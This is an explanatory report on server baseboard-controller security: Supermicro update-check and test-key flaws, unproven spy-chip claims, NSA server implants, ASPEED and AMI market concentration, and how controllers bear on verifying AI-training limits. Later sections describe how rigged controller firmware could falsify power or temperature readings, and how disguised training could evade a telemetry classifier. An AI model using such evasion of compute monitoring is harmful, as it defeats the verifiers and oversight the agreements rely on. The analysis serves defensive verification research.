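Four months before the first bulletin, Binarly had found a different problem with Supermicro's signatures. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) describes a key in Supermicro's controller firmware whose certificate is named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Developers usually guard test keys less carefully than the production keys that sign finished firmware. In the firmware Binarly examined, the controller held several public keys and accepted a signature that matched any of them, including the test key. Binarly listed 28 affected products, among them the X13SEM-F.

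Supermicro rejected the finding. It replied that the controller checks the whole image with the production key before it uses the test key on any part, and that the company strictly limits access to both keys. It wrote that the test key, despite its name, "is still a secure key".

Binarly agreed that the secret half of the key had not leaked and that nobody could exploit the problem at the time. But in *PKfail*, Matrosov and Pagani (2024) disputed that the test key was as well protected as the production key. Supermicro had probably generated the production key, but not the test key, in a hardware security module, a device that keeps secret keys from being copied. The test key's certificate was also valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production key's.

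One of AMI's test keys leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it stayed for several months in 2023. Device makers had been building that key into host firmware since 2018. In July 2024, Supermicro had to replace insecure AMI keys in some of its host firmware.

Supermicro mainly argued that the check of the whole image would catch anything the test key let through. Ivanov's work in 2025 showed that this check could fail, and the latest X13SEM-F firmware at that time still contained the test key. But an attacker would need the key's private half, and there is no sign that anyone outside Supermicro has it.

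### Who could have used the flaws?

To get past the update check, an attacker needs administrator access to the controller or, as Binarly points out, could trick an administrator into installing a doctored image. Supermicro rated each of the four later flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity, assuming that the attacker already has high privileges. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the official record of CVE-2025-12007, includes a second score of 8.4, which assumes local access to the system but no privileges. That assumption is harder to reconcile with Binarly's account, in which an administrator uploads the image.

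Supermicro wrote in all three bulletins that it knew of no malicious use. A January 2026 CISA entry in MITRE's record of CVE-2025-12006 also lists exploitation as "none". This is only moderately reassuring, because altered firmware can display a false version number, as iLOBleed did, and few operators inspect their controllers' flash chips. Binarly has since published its demonstration images, so the risk to unpatched controllers has probably grown.

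Administrator access is sometimes easy to get. In the 2026 scans, Moore found 241 devices that still had Supermicro's old factory password, which was the same on every unit. Newer Supermicro controllers each come with a unique password.

An administrator can already restart a server and replace its operating system, but the flaws can make that access last longer. Changing the password when an employee leaves or a reseller hands over a machine doesn't remove firmware that the previous administrator installed.

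The requirement doesn't protect the verifier in an AI agreement, because the prover administers its own servers. Before the final fix, a prover could have installed controller firmware that falsified power or temperature readings, and the controller would have accepted it as Supermicro's. The fix makes this much harder for the prover, but it doesn't prevent Supermicro from doing the same.

The flaws look like mistakes. Supermicro confirmed and repaired them, and credited the researchers. The flaws don't support the separate press claims that someone implanted spy chips in the company's boards.

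### Before and after

Supermicro's controllers had serious flaws long before 2025. Moore's history of the field includes USBAnywhere, a set of weaknesses that Altherr and Eclypsium published in 2019. The weaknesses were in the virtual-media service of older Supermicro controllers and could let someone on the network attach a virtual USB device to a server, in some cases without a valid password. The attacker didn't have to replace any firmware, so a sound signature check wouldn't have stopped the attack. Supermicro released fixes in 2019.

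Since Binarly's first bypass, Supermicro has announced more flaws in its controller firmware, one in October 2025 and four in November. In 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, found another through its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weak points. At least one large AI cloud company is therefore testing its controllers this way. According to VulDB's *Supermicro SMCI AS-2115HS-TNR 01.06.04/01.08.01 SMTP Service os command injection* (2026), the flaw could let someone with administrator rights run commands on the controller through its email settings, and might let them permanently compromise it.

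In July 2026 Supermicro published a fix for a flaw in another management service. Thomas-Krenn, a German company that sells servers with Supermicro boards, issued a notice about it. *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 and says that an authorised user could run code on the controller. Supermicro is also among the makers in *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026), a notice about that summer's findings from Moore's company, runZero. Nine of Moore's 123 confirmed flaws are in Supermicro products. runZero is withholding details of individual flaws until the makers have had time to respond.

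CoreWeave's flaw and the July flaw both let an attacker run code on a working controller. Neither involves the update check directly, but they could still weaken it on boards with the X13 check. An attacker who used such a flaw to gain full rights over the controller's Linux system might be able to switch off the restrictions that Supermicro added there in January and install firmware that survives a restart.

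## Has a server maker been shown to use the controller against its customers?

No publicly known case shows a server maker using a baseboard management controller against its customers. The most famous allegation is that Chinese agents hid spy chips in Supermicro's boards. Nobody has confirmed it, and Supermicro would be a victim if it were true. Leaked documents show that US intelligence developed implants for Dell and HP servers, but not that either company helped. Researchers have also found fixed keys and undocumented interfaces in firmware that makers themselves shipped, but outsiders can rarely tell why they are there.

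### The chip nobody has produced

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. According to Weaver's summary in *The China SuperMicro Hack* (2018), they reported that Chinese intelligence had bribed, threatened or cajoled at least four subcontracted factories in China into adding a chip smaller than a grain of rice to Supermicro's motherboards. The boards reportedly reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon.

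The chip was allegedly designed to insert a backdoor into the controller's software. The controller would then contact a Chinese-run server and wait for instructions, and the attackers could then take over the host.

Bloomberg gave few technical details, so hardware specialists tried to work out whether such a chip could function. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post by the Cambridge hardware-security researcher Markettos, examined Bloomberg's animation, which showed the chip between the controller and what was probably the controller's flash chip. There it could change a few bytes as the controller read its firmware, perhaps just enough to make the controller fetch its operating system from another computer. The board's controller was ASPEED's AST2400, and Markettos found no sign that it required signed firmware. The mechanism was therefore plausible,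 but Markettos warned that there were "few facts, and much supposition", and that the animation might only be an artist's concept.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called it "100 percent a lie". The US homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence said they had no evidence for it, and the NSA was "befuddled", according to quotations collected by Supermicro (2021). ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* quotes Joe Grand, a hardware expert named in the article, as having seen no proof of the attack. It also reports that Joe Fitzpatrick, another expert named there, was uncomfortable with how Bloomberg had presented it. Bloomberg defended the story as thoroughly vetted, in a statement quoted by Business Insider.

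Supermicro picked quotations that helped its case, and an intelligence agency may have reasons to deny a secret investigation. Cook's denial is harder to dismiss because it was unambiguous and because shareholders could sue a listed company that lied about such a matter.

Supermicro also hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello & Co, citing a person familiar with the work. The sample included the type of board in Bloomberg's pictures and boards bought by the companies Bloomberg had named. Supermicro (2018) told customers in a letter that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". But the company disclosed little about how the review was done, according to *Supermicro*, a Tom's Hardware news report on the letter. A sample can also miss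 boards altered for particular customers, and the letter's conclusion covers hardware, not firmware.

The strongest evidence against the story is that no one has publicly produced an altered board. When the story appeared, Weaver expected independent confirmation within weeks, because one company needed only to find one altered server and give it to a security firm. If each of 30 companies had a 10% chance of finding a chip and making it public, independently of the others, the probability that none would do so is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The true chances are unknown, and the companies might have shared a reason to stay silent, such as a government request. Even so, the story as Bloomberg told it is unlikely after eight years without an altered board.

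Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, made a similar point about the lack of a photograph, and added that spies had easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. Some readers of Markettos's post asked why the attackers hadn't installed malicious firmware at the factory instead. One answer was that the owner's next update would erase it, while a chip would survive. But the later iLOBleed implant, which was malicious firmware, survived by faking the update, so an attacker may not need the chip.

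Robertson and Riley published a second report in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, it alleged that in 2010 the US Defense Department had found thousands of servers sending network data to China and traced the problem to Supermicro motherboards. The report also described a similar incident at Intel in 2014 and an FBI investigation that began in 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro employees. Supermicro replied that the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation. That doesn't settle much, because investigators monitoring a company's employees would be unlikely to tell the company.

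The sources were the main weakness of the second report too. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) noted that Bloomberg relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand accounts and did not try to strengthen the claims about Apple and Amazon. The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm the alleged Defense Department incident. According to CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, some US agencies kept buying Supermicro's products, reportedly for unclassified work.

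Even if the 2018 story were proven, it would not show that Supermicro acted against its customers, because the alleged culprits were its subcontractors and a foreign state. The FBI reportedly looked into Supermicro employees, which is more relevant to the question, but the outcome of that investigation is unknown.

### Implants from a government catalogue

The evidence for implants in Dell and HP servers is much better because it comes from the NSA, which built the implants. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published an internal NSA catalogue of spying tools from about 2008. *DEITYBOUNCE* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the page on a tool for four models of Dell PowerEdge server. The tool hid in the host's start-up firmware and ran while the operating system was loading, so it could reinstall spying software on the machine.

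IRONCHEF did a similar job on an HP ProLiant server, but needed extra hardware. Schneier's *IRONCHEF* reproduces the description of an implant with a two-way radio, connected to the server over I2C, a link that controllers also use. If someone removed the spying software, the NSA could use IRONCHEF to get back in, find out why the software was gone and reinstall it. The agency listed the tool as ready for immediate delivery, at a unit cost of $0.

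The agency installed IRONCHEF through "interdiction", which means intercepting equipment before it reaches the customer. Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* relays Der Spiegel's account of deliveries diverted to "load stations", where agents could tamper with them. It also notes that nothing in the catalogue indicates that the manufacturers helped or knew. The use of interdiction is consistent with their not being involved, since an agency with Dell's or HP's cooperation could have had the changes made at the factory.

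The catalogue lists the tools that were available but doesn't show how often anyone used them or against whom. These two tools also attacked the host's firmware rather than its controller. But IRONCHEF gave the NSA a separate piece of hardware with its own connection and a way to restore software on the host. Today's servers ship with a controller that offers all of this, so a spy agency would need to add less.

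### Keys and interfaces that the makers shipped

Moore's 2026 study contains the best recent examples of access that came from the maker. One is in Huawei's controller firmware, which supports SNMP, an old protocol for monitoring equipment over a network. Moore found that the firmware comes with a default SNMP key tied to an administrator account. Anyone who has the key can restart the system or upgrade its firmware. Resetting the account's password doesn't change the key, so an owner who reset only the password after a suspected break-in would not shut out an intruder who had the key.

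Besides the flaws described earlier, NVIDIA's researchers report finding something comparable in AMI's firmware, an undocumented interface that let anyone with a controller login read and change the memory of a running program, with no limit on where or how much. They used it to run their own code on the controller. Engineers might well build such a tool to find faults during development and forget to remove it.

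The firmware in Dell's latest controller contains a fallback encryption key called "TEMP_SECRET", which looks even more like an accident because the developers had marked it for removal before release. It is harder to see an innocent reason for a key that survives a password reset, but different teams may have written the password and SNMP code without considering each other's work.

Some of what people call backdoors is public. Dell prints its old factory password in the manual, and Moore found 1,442 devices still using it. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reported that research presented at the DEF CON conference described IPMI itself as a "sanctioned backdoor". The IPMI 2.0 standard requires a controller to send a crackable form of a user's password before that user has proved who they are, and almost half of the devices in Moore's internal sample did so. This is a serious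 design flaw, but the standard is public, and Farmer described the problem in 2013.

In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in AMI's controller firmware to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, the first controller flaw on that list. The listing is not evidence that AMI itself misused the flaw. Other researchers can't judge whether any of the flaws Moore found look deliberate until runZero publishes the remaining details.

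### Telling a backdoor from a mistake

Jacob Appelbaum, who had worked on Der Spiegel's report, presented the NSA catalogue to security specialists and described a tool that used a debugging port on Dell servers. Such ports let engineers test or replace firmware. Appelbaum asked whether this was "a bug or a backdoor", according to iTnews' *Dell, others named in NSA spying program*.

The code alone often can't show whether a flaw was deliberate. A programmer who forgets to check the length of an incoming message and one who leaves the check out on purpose produce the same firmware, so a competent saboteur would choose a common mistake. If a researcher found it, the maker could confirm the flaw, release a fix and thank the researcher, just as an honest maker would.

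Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change an outsider's mind. If *D* means that a flaw is deliberate, *A* that it is accidental, and *E* is what the researcher found, then

P(*D*|*E*) / P(*A*|*E*) = [P(*E*|*D*) / P(*E*|*A*)] × [P(*D*) / P(*A*)].

The last term is the odds that the flaw was deliberate, before looking at the finding. The middle term is how much more likely the finding is if someone planted the flaw than if it was an accident. For a missing length check, this is close to 1, so the odds barely change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one serious flaw in a hundred is deliberate, and that a key surviving a password reset is five times as likely in a deliberate backdoor as in an accidental one. Finding such a key raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, or about a 5% chance that it was deliberate.

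Evidence of concealment would count for much more, because accidents seldom produce code that deletes its own log entries or stays inactive during testing. It would also be suspicious if one customer received a signed firmware image with a function that no other customer's copy had. A way in that only the maker could use would deserve more attention than a fixed password, which anybody can extract from the firmware. But it might still have an innocent explanation, such as a protected debugging function.

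The most direct evidence is usually inside the company. Its development records should show who added a piece of code, who reviewed it and what reason they gave. Outsiders rarely see these records without a leak, a court order or an employee who is willing to talk. Network records could also show that someone at the maker had used the controller to get access, but only if the operator kept them.

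Repeated failures to fix a flaw are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they may seem. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes for its update check, which might happen if a company were protecting a backdoor or if its developers blocked only the example they were shown and missed the general problem.

A maker can sign whatever firmware it likes, so it does not need a flaw to run malicious code on the controller. That makes any particular flaw less likely to be deliberate. But a planted flaw would be easier to deny than a hostile update, because it could pass for a mistake. If a customer kept a copy of a malicious image with the maker's valid signature, the maker would have little defence except to claim that someone had stolen its key.

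### Would a maker risk its business?

The best reason to trust server makers is that one caught using controllers against a large customer could expect to lose its other large customers, along with most foreign governments. Large customers buy thousands of machines at a time, employ security specialists and can switch suppliers. Supermicro's shares fell roughly 40% on the day of Bloomberg's first report, although nobody had produced an altered board and the report did not accuse the company of taking part.

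Yet Supermicro recovered, and by 2026 it was the second-largest server brand. Customers evidently will buy from a maker despite unproven suspicions, so the deterrent depends on the maker being caught with good evidence. It works best against mass surveillance, because each additional target raises the chance of discovery. A maker that acted once against a single customer would run a much smaller risk.

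The deterrent also weakens when customers have no other supplier. Martindale (2026) reported in July 2026, in *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal*, that demand for NVIDIA's hardware was still growing despite the affair, and that the hardware remained worth smuggling despite China's efforts to develop its own chips. The scandal concerns smuggling, not misuse of controllers, so it doesn't show that customers would forgive a maker for using the controller against them. But a buyer who gets scarce AI servers through smugglers can't easily complain to the maker or change supplier.

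War removes much of a server maker's remaining incentive not to sabotage its customers. The maker has no sales to protect in an enemy state it can no longer sell to, and its own government may treat sabotage as a patriotic duty. State pressure can have a similar effect in peacetime. A company ordered by its government to sign a hostile update and keep quiet about it would be punished for refusing, but might not lose any customers by obeying. Rival states would have to plan for both situations before relying on each other's servers in an AI agreement.

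The case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, shows that a supplier backed by a state can deceive its customers for decades. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and used it to sell weakened machines to governments around the world. Newspapers reported suspicions in the 1990s, but the company stayed in business until 2018, and journalists did not document who had owned it until 2020.

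## How far does the industry depend on ASPEED chips and AMI firmware?

In late 2024 ASPEED supplied about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, and many of the servers that use them run AMI's firmware. A serious mistake by either company can therefore affect servers from many brands at once, and both have made one. Buyers also have few other suppliers, which weakens the commercial pressure on both to stay honest.

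### How large is ASPEED's share?

The 70% figure comes from a November 2024 report in the Taipei Times. In March 2026 the trade paper DIGITIMES still described ASPEED as "dominating" the sector. *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技*, by the investment blogger brodoginvestment, relays a broker's forecast of 84% for 2026. That forecast is second-hand, so 70% remains the best dated figure. The 70% figure covers all kinds of servers, and ASPEED's share of AI servers could be higher, because NVIDIA uses its chips, or lower, because some cloud companies design their own AI servers and may choose another supplier.

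ASPEED's revenue has grown quickly since then, rising from NT$6.46 billion in 2024 to NT$9.08 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. In the first eight months of 2026 it reached NT$10.2 billion, 74% more than a year earlier, as 卓 reported in *信驊董座林鴻明：Q4反映成本進行調漲！明年訂單超過今年營收* (2026). These figures don't show how many controllers ASPEED shipped, because it also sells other products and its newer controllers cost more.

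The chip is cheap enough for buyers to overlook. The Taipei Times reported that ASPEED's chairman, Chris Lin, said NVIDIA considers it essential but "inexpensive". ASPEED's revenue for those eight months was roughly $320 million, while buyers worldwide spent $166 billion on servers in the second quarter alone. On average, ASPEED receives less than one dollar of every thousand spent on servers. A server maker that designed its own controller would save little and have to rewrite much of its firmware.

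Customers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that switching from ASPEED is hard. Supply-chain shortages kept the company from meeting all its orders in the first half of the year, and it planned to raise prices by at least 10% in the fourth quarter. Lin said in September that talks with customers about the increase were going smoothly and that orders for 2027 already exceeded 2026's total revenue. As chairman, Lin has reason to sound confident, but customers with a ready alternative would probably have resisted more.

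### Where the chips come from

ASPEED had only 126 employees in March 2024, according to Quartr. It is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, with branches in Taipei and San Jose, California. It designs chips and outsources most of the manufacturing. TSMC makes the AST2700, and other companies package and test ASPEED's chips. One of them, ASE, has agreed to reserve capacity for ASPEED in 2027 and 2028, according to 三立新聞網's *信驊敲定「神教」長約 鎖定AI晶片產能至2028年底！本土法人報告曝* (2026).

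An attacker could try to secretly alter the controller at any of these companies. A change to ASPEED's design would reach every chip made from it, including those in the attacker's own country, but a change at a packaging plant could be limited to one batch, which would make it harder to find.

NVIDIA's GB200 racks use the AST2600, as do Supermicro's X12, X13, H12 and H13 platforms. Its successor, the AST2700, has arrived later than planned. In June 2024 ASPEED Technology expected mass production in 2025. By May 2025 it had moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Taipei Times. In June 2026 Lin expected shipments to rise quickly in 2027, at a much higher price than the AST2600's, according to Central News Agency's *ASPEED* (2026). Most AI servers in use at the end of 2026 therefore probably still have the AST2600 or an older chip, without the Caliptra root of trust.

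### Nuvoton, HPE and the Chinese designs

ASPEED's best-known rival is Nuvoton. In February 2025 DIGITIMES reported that Nuvoton was preparing to mass-produce a controller it had developed with Microsoft. In May 2026 DIGITIMES linked rising demand for Nuvoton's controllers to AI racks that need up to 120 of them. *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company expects faster growth in 2027, with cloud providers and start-ups among its new customers. ASPEED's lead may therefore shrink in the largest data centres, but buyers who switch to Nuvoton will still depend on a Taiwanese designer.

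Even a company that designs its own controller may depend on an outside supplier for its AI servers. HPE designs the iLO chip for its ProLiant servers, but its Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, runs AMI's firmware instead of using iLO.

Several Chinese organisations also design controllers. *Global Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) for Server Market Research Report 2026*, sold by MarketPublishers, names nine key companies, all Chinese except ASPEED and Nuvoton. The Chinese companies include Loongson, Phytium and Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon. Being listed is not evidence of large sales. Huawei has used HiSilicon controllers in its own servers, so its AI servers are the most likely place to find a Chinese controller. There is little public evidence about the use of the other Chinese designs in AI clusters.

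A Chinese cluster that used Chinese controllers would not depend on Taiwan for them. A foreign inspector would then also have to examine a chip that comes from the prover's own country and that few outside researchers have studied.

### AMI's part

AMI is an American company based in Duluth, Georgia. It has written firmware for several generations of ASPEED's chips.

The Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE says in *BMC (Baseboard Management Controller)* that all its servers and motherboards have an ASPEED controller with AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The page names older ASPEED chips, so GIGABYTE's newest products may differ. AMI (2024) announced a product based on OpenBMC for ASPEED's AST2700, so customers who want open-source code may still get their firmware from AMI.

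AMI keeps writing code for controllers already in service, so a hostile employee there could reach existing servers of several brands through an ordinary update. A hostile employee at ASPEED, by contrast, would mostly have to wait for customers to buy new chips.

### The 2019 flaw in ASPEED's chips

In January 2019 Stewart Smith, an engineer at IBM, disclosed a flaw in the AST2400 and AST2500. Both chips contain hardware bridges that let the host read and write the controller's memory. These bridges are useful for development and repair, but the chips started with them open, and many server makers' firmware never closed them.

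The flaw CVE-2019-6260 let anyone with administrator rights on a server's host take over the controller without its password. They could read its memory, replace its firmware or disable it. The flaw affected servers running AMI's, Supermicro's and OpenBMC's firmware because it was in the default settings of the ASPEED chips that all three ran on. A buyer who had chosen different brands for safety could therefore have had the same flaw in every server.

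ASPEED couldn't alter the chips already in data centres, but a firmware update could close the bridges. Each server maker had to release its own update, and each operator had to install it. Repairs were slow, and in 2022 researchers could still take over the controller of a server made by Quanta, which the Taipei Times lists among ASPEED's biggest customers and among NVIDIA's suppliers.

A prover could have used the flaw, like Supermicro's faulty update check, to falsify its own controllers' readings. Isolating the management network would not have prevented this.

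### The 2025 flaw in AMI's firmware

AMI's worst known flaw, CVE-2024-54085, also concerned the connection between the host and the controller, but an attacker could use it over a network. Software on the host can send Redfish commands to the controller through an internal link. The firmware trusted requests from this link, but it identified them using information that the sender writes in the request. An attacker elsewhere on the network could therefore pretend to be the host and get full administrator access without logging in.

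AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates the flaw's disclosure to 11 March 2025 and lists two affected series of MegaRAC, versions 12.0 to 12.6 and 13.0 to 13.4. AMI fixed it in versions 12.7 and 13.5. The server makers then had to build the fix into their own firmware.

NIST's official record links the flaw to nine NetApp storage products. The flaw also affected servers from ASUS, ASRock Rack and HPE (the Cray XD670). A company running NetApp storage and AI servers from one of the other brands could have been exposed on both, and would have had to wait for two separate updates.

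Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says an intruder could use the flaw to install malicious firmware, damage hardware by raising its voltage, or restart servers in an endless loop that the owner could stop only by going to the machines. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells products that find such weaknesses, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the attacks it describes are consistent with what other researchers have done after taking over a controller.

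On 25 June 2025, 106 days after the disclosure, CVE-2024-54085 became the first controller flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. US federal agencies had three weeks to fix it or stop using the affected products. The listing shows that CISA had evidence of real attacks, but it doesn't identify the attackers or victims. Nobody has publicly shown that the victims included an AI cluster.

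The number of exposed machines is also uncertain. Censys found 4,110 devices on the open internet that seemed to run MegaRAC, judging by their security certificates, but it couldn't tell which had the fix. The count leaves out controllers on private management networks, where large operators normally keep them.

In 2023, Eclypsium reported a similar, earlier flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that let attackers bypass the login by falsifying information in a request. Flaws published in 2022 included default credentials that gave full control of the controller's operating system. NVIDIA's researchers separately found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware. Server makers had little influence over how quickly AMI improved the shared code, although customers blamed them for the result.

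### One design or several?

Simple arithmetic helps to show what a buyer would gain from more variety. Suppose that *k* controller designs have equal shares of the market, and that each has a probability *p* of turning out to have a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the others. The expected share of servers affected is *p*, however many designs there are. The probability that every server is affected is *p*ᵏ, and the probability that at least some are is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With an invented value of 10% for *p*, the results are:

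| Number of designs | Expected share of servers affected | Chance that all are affected | Chance that some are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.01% | 34% |

Using several BMC designs makes it much less likely that all servers fail together, but more likely that some of them fail. A government that fears losing all its AI clusters in a crisis should therefore prefer several designs. A verifier may prefer a single design, because a prover that wants to cheat needs only one type of server with a useful flaw.

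The designs also have to be independent, and brand names don't reliably show whether they are. In 2019 three firmware families shared a flaw because they ran on the same chips, and in 2025 several makers' servers shared another because they used the same firmware. An operator that buys from four brands, all with ASPEED chips and AMI firmware, is close to the case in the first row of the table.

The table leaves out another advantage of a single design, which is that inspection can reduce *p*. By examining the AST2600 once, experts learn something about millions of servers. Two outside teams studied MegaRAC and reported flaws that AMI then fixed for all its customers. If the same experts had to divide their time between ten controllers, they would probably know each one less well. A rare controller may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it.

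Attackers benefit from a common design too, since a flaw in it exposes more servers to attack. But much of that harm comes from slow updates, so operators can reduce it by installing fixes promptly, whereas they can't so easily make up for a lack of expert inspection. The case for one well-examined design seems stronger for checking an AI agreement, provided that the two sides can inspect it in far more depth than any customer does now. There is a stronger case for several designs when the aim is to keep servers running during a conflict.

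### Who would distrust a Taiwanese designer?

A chip designed by ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, has some appeal for an agreement between the United States and China because neither government directly controls the company. But both have reasons to doubt that ASPEED would stay independent under pressure.

Beijing could point to ASPEED's American connections. ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC* notes that Intel's investment arm put money into the company in 2011, before it went public. ASPEED says it bought a server-management business from the American chip company Broadcom in 2016. Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASPEED and Lattice Partner to Deliver Flexible Server Management* (2026) reports that ASPEED introduced a management chip in 2026 that it developed with Lattice, another American company. These are ordinary business links, not evidence of a backdoor. Beijing would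 probably worry more about Taiwan's dependence on American weapons and political support, which gives Washington a way to press the island's government and, through it, a company there.

Taiwan has also begun to act against AI server smuggling, which increased after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Taipei Times reported that the authorities had detained three people accused of using false documents to export such servers, in the island's first such crackdown. In Beijing's view, Taiwan is already helping to enforce American policy. China also claims Taiwan as its territory, so it might refuse to sign an agreement that treated a Taiwanese company as a neutral third party.

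Chinese companies nevertheless buy ASPEED's chips. Lenovo's current controller, for example, uses the AST2600. These purchases show that the chips are commercially acceptable, but a government would apply a higher standard to a cluster it considers vital to its security.

The US government would have different fears. Chinese intelligence could recruit someone at ASPEED or one of its suppliers, and in a company this small one engineer may have access to a large part of a design. If China took control of Taiwan, it could order ASPEED to alter future chips. It would also get the full designs of existing chips, which would make undiscovered flaws easier to find. But it would not get the server makers' signing keys, so it couldn't simply send new firmware to controllers already in American data centres.

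The firmware would probably worry the Chinese government more than the chip. If a cluster's controllers run MegaRAC, their code and years of updates come from AMI, a company in the US state of Georgia that has to obey American courts. Using a Taiwanese chip does not reduce that risk.

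## Which ways of monitoring a training cluster rely on the controller?

A verifier that accepts power and temperature readings from the servers relies almost completely on the baseboard management controller. Monitoring software on the host also depends on it, because on some boards the controller can tamper with the host. A verifier's own power meters and network taps work without the controller, although firmware that slows the GPUs or causes errors could still spoil the results. Attestation and purpose-built hardware rely on the controller less than the servers' own readings do, but more than the verifier's meters and taps.

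The researchers who propose these methods write little about controllers. Most of the judgements below about a dishonest controller, one whose firmware was written to deceive, are therefore this report's own inferences from what controllers are known to do.

### Who might misuse it?

The prover might use the controller to hide forbidden work, such as a training run above the agreed limit. It owns the servers, knows the administrator passwords and can open the machines. If it lacks the maker's signing key, it needs to exploit a flaw like those in Supermicro's update check. But *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) plans for a prover that is a government acting with all its domestic companies. If one of those companies made the servers, the prover also has the key.

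A server maker, or the government it answers to, might want to copy the prover's models or sabotage its training. The maker has the signing key but may have no way to reach the controllers. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, describe two ways AI hardware could be sabotaged. It could fail suddenly, on a signal or at a set time, or make small, unpredictable errors that delay development. They compare the small errors to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They were writing about backdoors in monitoring hardware, but a controller that can change voltages or power limits might do similar damage.

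The verifier's side has the most access if it made the servers. It then has the signing key, and the agreement gives it inspectors in the building and an approved route for sending monitoring data out. A leak hidden in approved reports would be harder to notice than a connection to an unknown address. In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier wants the prover's model weights, code and training data. It might also want to be able to shut the cluster down in a crisis.

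While the agreement lasts, all of them have reason to stay hidden. Cankaya borrows a rule for such adversaries from cryptography. Cheating isn't worthwhile when *q* × *C* > *G*, where *q* is the probability of getting caught, *C* is the loss from getting caught and *G* is the expected gain. The monitoring therefore doesn't have to be perfect. If the loss would be ten times the expected gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

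The rule works less well when a cheater can blame a malfunction. A mismatch in the data could come from sabotage, a software bug or a cosmic ray, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance how they would investigate one. Controllers make the cause harder to identify because their firmware sometimes misreports by accident, as it did on the GB300.

Controllers also affect how far an attack by a state could spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a state's laboratories could alter individual chips but not thousands of them, so a backdoor added during design or manufacture is the more serious threat. A hostile controller update with a valid signature could reach as many machines as such a backdoor, and it could arrive years after the sale.

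### The methods that are ready now

Ansari's paper classifies 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Seven monitor what computers are doing, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

Coarse power monitoring and on-site inspections can be deployed now. Most of the other methods that a treaty between rivals would need, such as tamper-resistant counters inside the chips, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Until then, a verifier has to work largely with existing servers, including their controllers.

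### Power and temperature readings from the servers

In the simplest method, the prover sends the verifier the telemetry that its controllers already collect. Petrie and Aarne describe this kind of physical monitoring as the purpose of the out-of-band network.

Such readings can show roughly how much computing takes place. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model from 2022 whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, and a single GB300 rack can now draw almost as much. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Ansari found no study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

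A rigged controller could report any numbers, or none. It could also send the verifier's side more detail than the agreement allowed. The verifier can compare the total reported power with the building's electricity meter. This would reveal whole racks of busy GPUs missing from the reports, but not a switch from permitted to forbidden work that used about the same amount of power.

### Classifying work from GPU readings

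More detailed readings can reveal what kind of work a GPU is doing. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings from each GPU every second, including its power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models. A classifier made of 400 decision trees distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

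The method works because training needs extra steps. A model answers a question by passing data forward through its network. In training it also passes corrections backward, which takes about twice as much computation, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier against 20 families of disguise and retrained it after each round. It did worst against an opponent who had studied its inner workings, catching 43–87% of those attempts when it hadn't been trained on the disguise used.

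Even when no work was disguised, the classifier misclassified about 3% of the half-minute recordings of permitted work as training. If those errors were spread evenly, one GPU doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to look for patterns over longer periods, and a cheat could plausibly blame some real alarms on the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, an NVIDIA library that reads these values through software on the host. The controller is not normally on that route, so it would have to take over the host to change them. But a verifier might not want to use this route, because the prover controls the host's software. Rahman and Tajdari write that their result holds for an owner-operated cluster only if the readings at their source, the channel that carries them and the monitoring program are all protected from tampering.

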